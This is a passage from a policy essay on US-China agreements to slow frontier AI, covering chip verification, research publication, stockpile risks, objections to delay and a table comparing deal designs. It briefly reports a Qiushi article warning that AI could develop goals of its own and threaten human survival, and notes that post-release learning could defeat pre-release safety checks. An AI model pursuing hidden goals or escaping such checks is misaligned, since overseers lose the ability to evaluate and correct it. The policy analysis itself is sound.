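The arithmetic supports this in the short run. If a training run used a tenth of the declared chips for three months, a secret project that managed to gather all the undeclared chips would need about 30 months to match it. But the public projects would be going slowly on purpose, and a cheat would have 11 years in this scenario. Inspectors would therefore have to find a secret project eventually, even if it started far behind.

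Publishing everything would also help cheaters. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses a point in the scenario where researchers find a way for models to keep learning after release. The discovery would be very valuable, but it would defeat safety checks that depend on studying a model before release, and it would be a "huge gift" to secret projects. The case for publishing it anyway is that people everywhere would see the danger and could agree to stop, whereas a company that made the discovery in private might use it.

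*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* describes another objection, from Tom Davidson. The agreement would let countries accumulate huge numbers of chips while restricting what they did with them. If it broke down, those chips would be "dry tinder" for an intelligence explosion. For example, if the number of chips doubled every two years and the agreement collapsed after 11 years, the race would restart with about 45 times as many chips. The follow-up suggests limiting chips more and algorithms less, which would also be easier to enforce. But this would slow growth in the ordinary uses of AI that make the deal attractive.

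### Objections to any slowdown

Every proposal depends on trust or inspection that the United States and China currently lack. American companies' calls for pacing have not reassured China, where critics described them as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. There are some signs of shared concern. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an article in November warning that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. But the article did not call for slower development, and even if both governments are concerned, neither can tell from that alone what the other is doing.

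The two governments could start by monitoring what they can already see from outside, such as the construction of large data centres, and add closer inspections later. This would not catch secret research, but such research matters less while developers still need many chips to use it. If better algorithms removed that need, none of these designs would work for long.

Restraint may also protect the companies that are already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who expect government intervention mainly to preserve the profits of established firms. How much a rule protects these firms depends on its design. A large company can afford audits and monitoring equipment that would ruin a small one, so governments could exempt developers with too few chips to build anything dangerous. Plan A would go further and make the leading companies publish the methods that keep them ahead, so they would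 probably oppose it.

The hardest of these objections to dismiss is that people would die during a delay whom more powerful AI could have saved. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Suppose safe superintelligence would save 20 million lives a year, about a third of all deaths. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point, counting only the eight billion people now alive. The ten-year delay in Plan A would have to reduce it by more than 2.5 points. Someone who expected the extra time to halve the risk would accept either delay if they put the risk at 10%, but would reject the longer one if they put it at 1%. Existing AI could save some of those lives in the meantime, which would make waiting less harmful.

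### What each side would have to accept

| Design | What the stronger side must accept | What the weaker side must accept | What happens to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by sabotage | Its projects stay open to attack | It must keep the means to attack, and risk war by using them | It loses computing power |
| Moratorium | It gives up its lead and admits inspectors | It admits inspectors and stops trying to catch up | It faces whatever penalties the other members will impose |
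| Pacing | It slows down first | It doesn't use the delay to overtake | It loses trust, or breaks the law where there is one |
| Joint programme | It shares its best methods | It gives up an independent programme | It loses access but keeps the knowledge |
| Plan A | It publishes its research and lets others catch up | It admits monitors and puts chips within its rival's reach | Its rival can destroy its newest chips |

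The stronger side generally has more to lose from an agreement, and the weaker side has more reason to distrust one. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He recommends that the United States be ready to threaten to "throttle" China's progress to encourage a deal in which both countries slow down. Threats might get China to negotiate, but they would also support the Chinese view that American talk of safety is meant to hold China back. Amodei's proposal has a similar problem, since he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its chip controls. Offering to relax those controls as China admitted inspectors would give it more reason to agree, but it would also leave China with more chips if it later cheated.

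Lifland suggests a way to test whether China would agree. The United States would pause its AI research as soon as possible to show that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China remained determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. With a lead of six to 12 months, the United States would still be three to nine months ahead after a three-month pause, even if China did not slow down. The pause would cost American companies revenue and investment, and the government would need to persuade them that it would let them start again.
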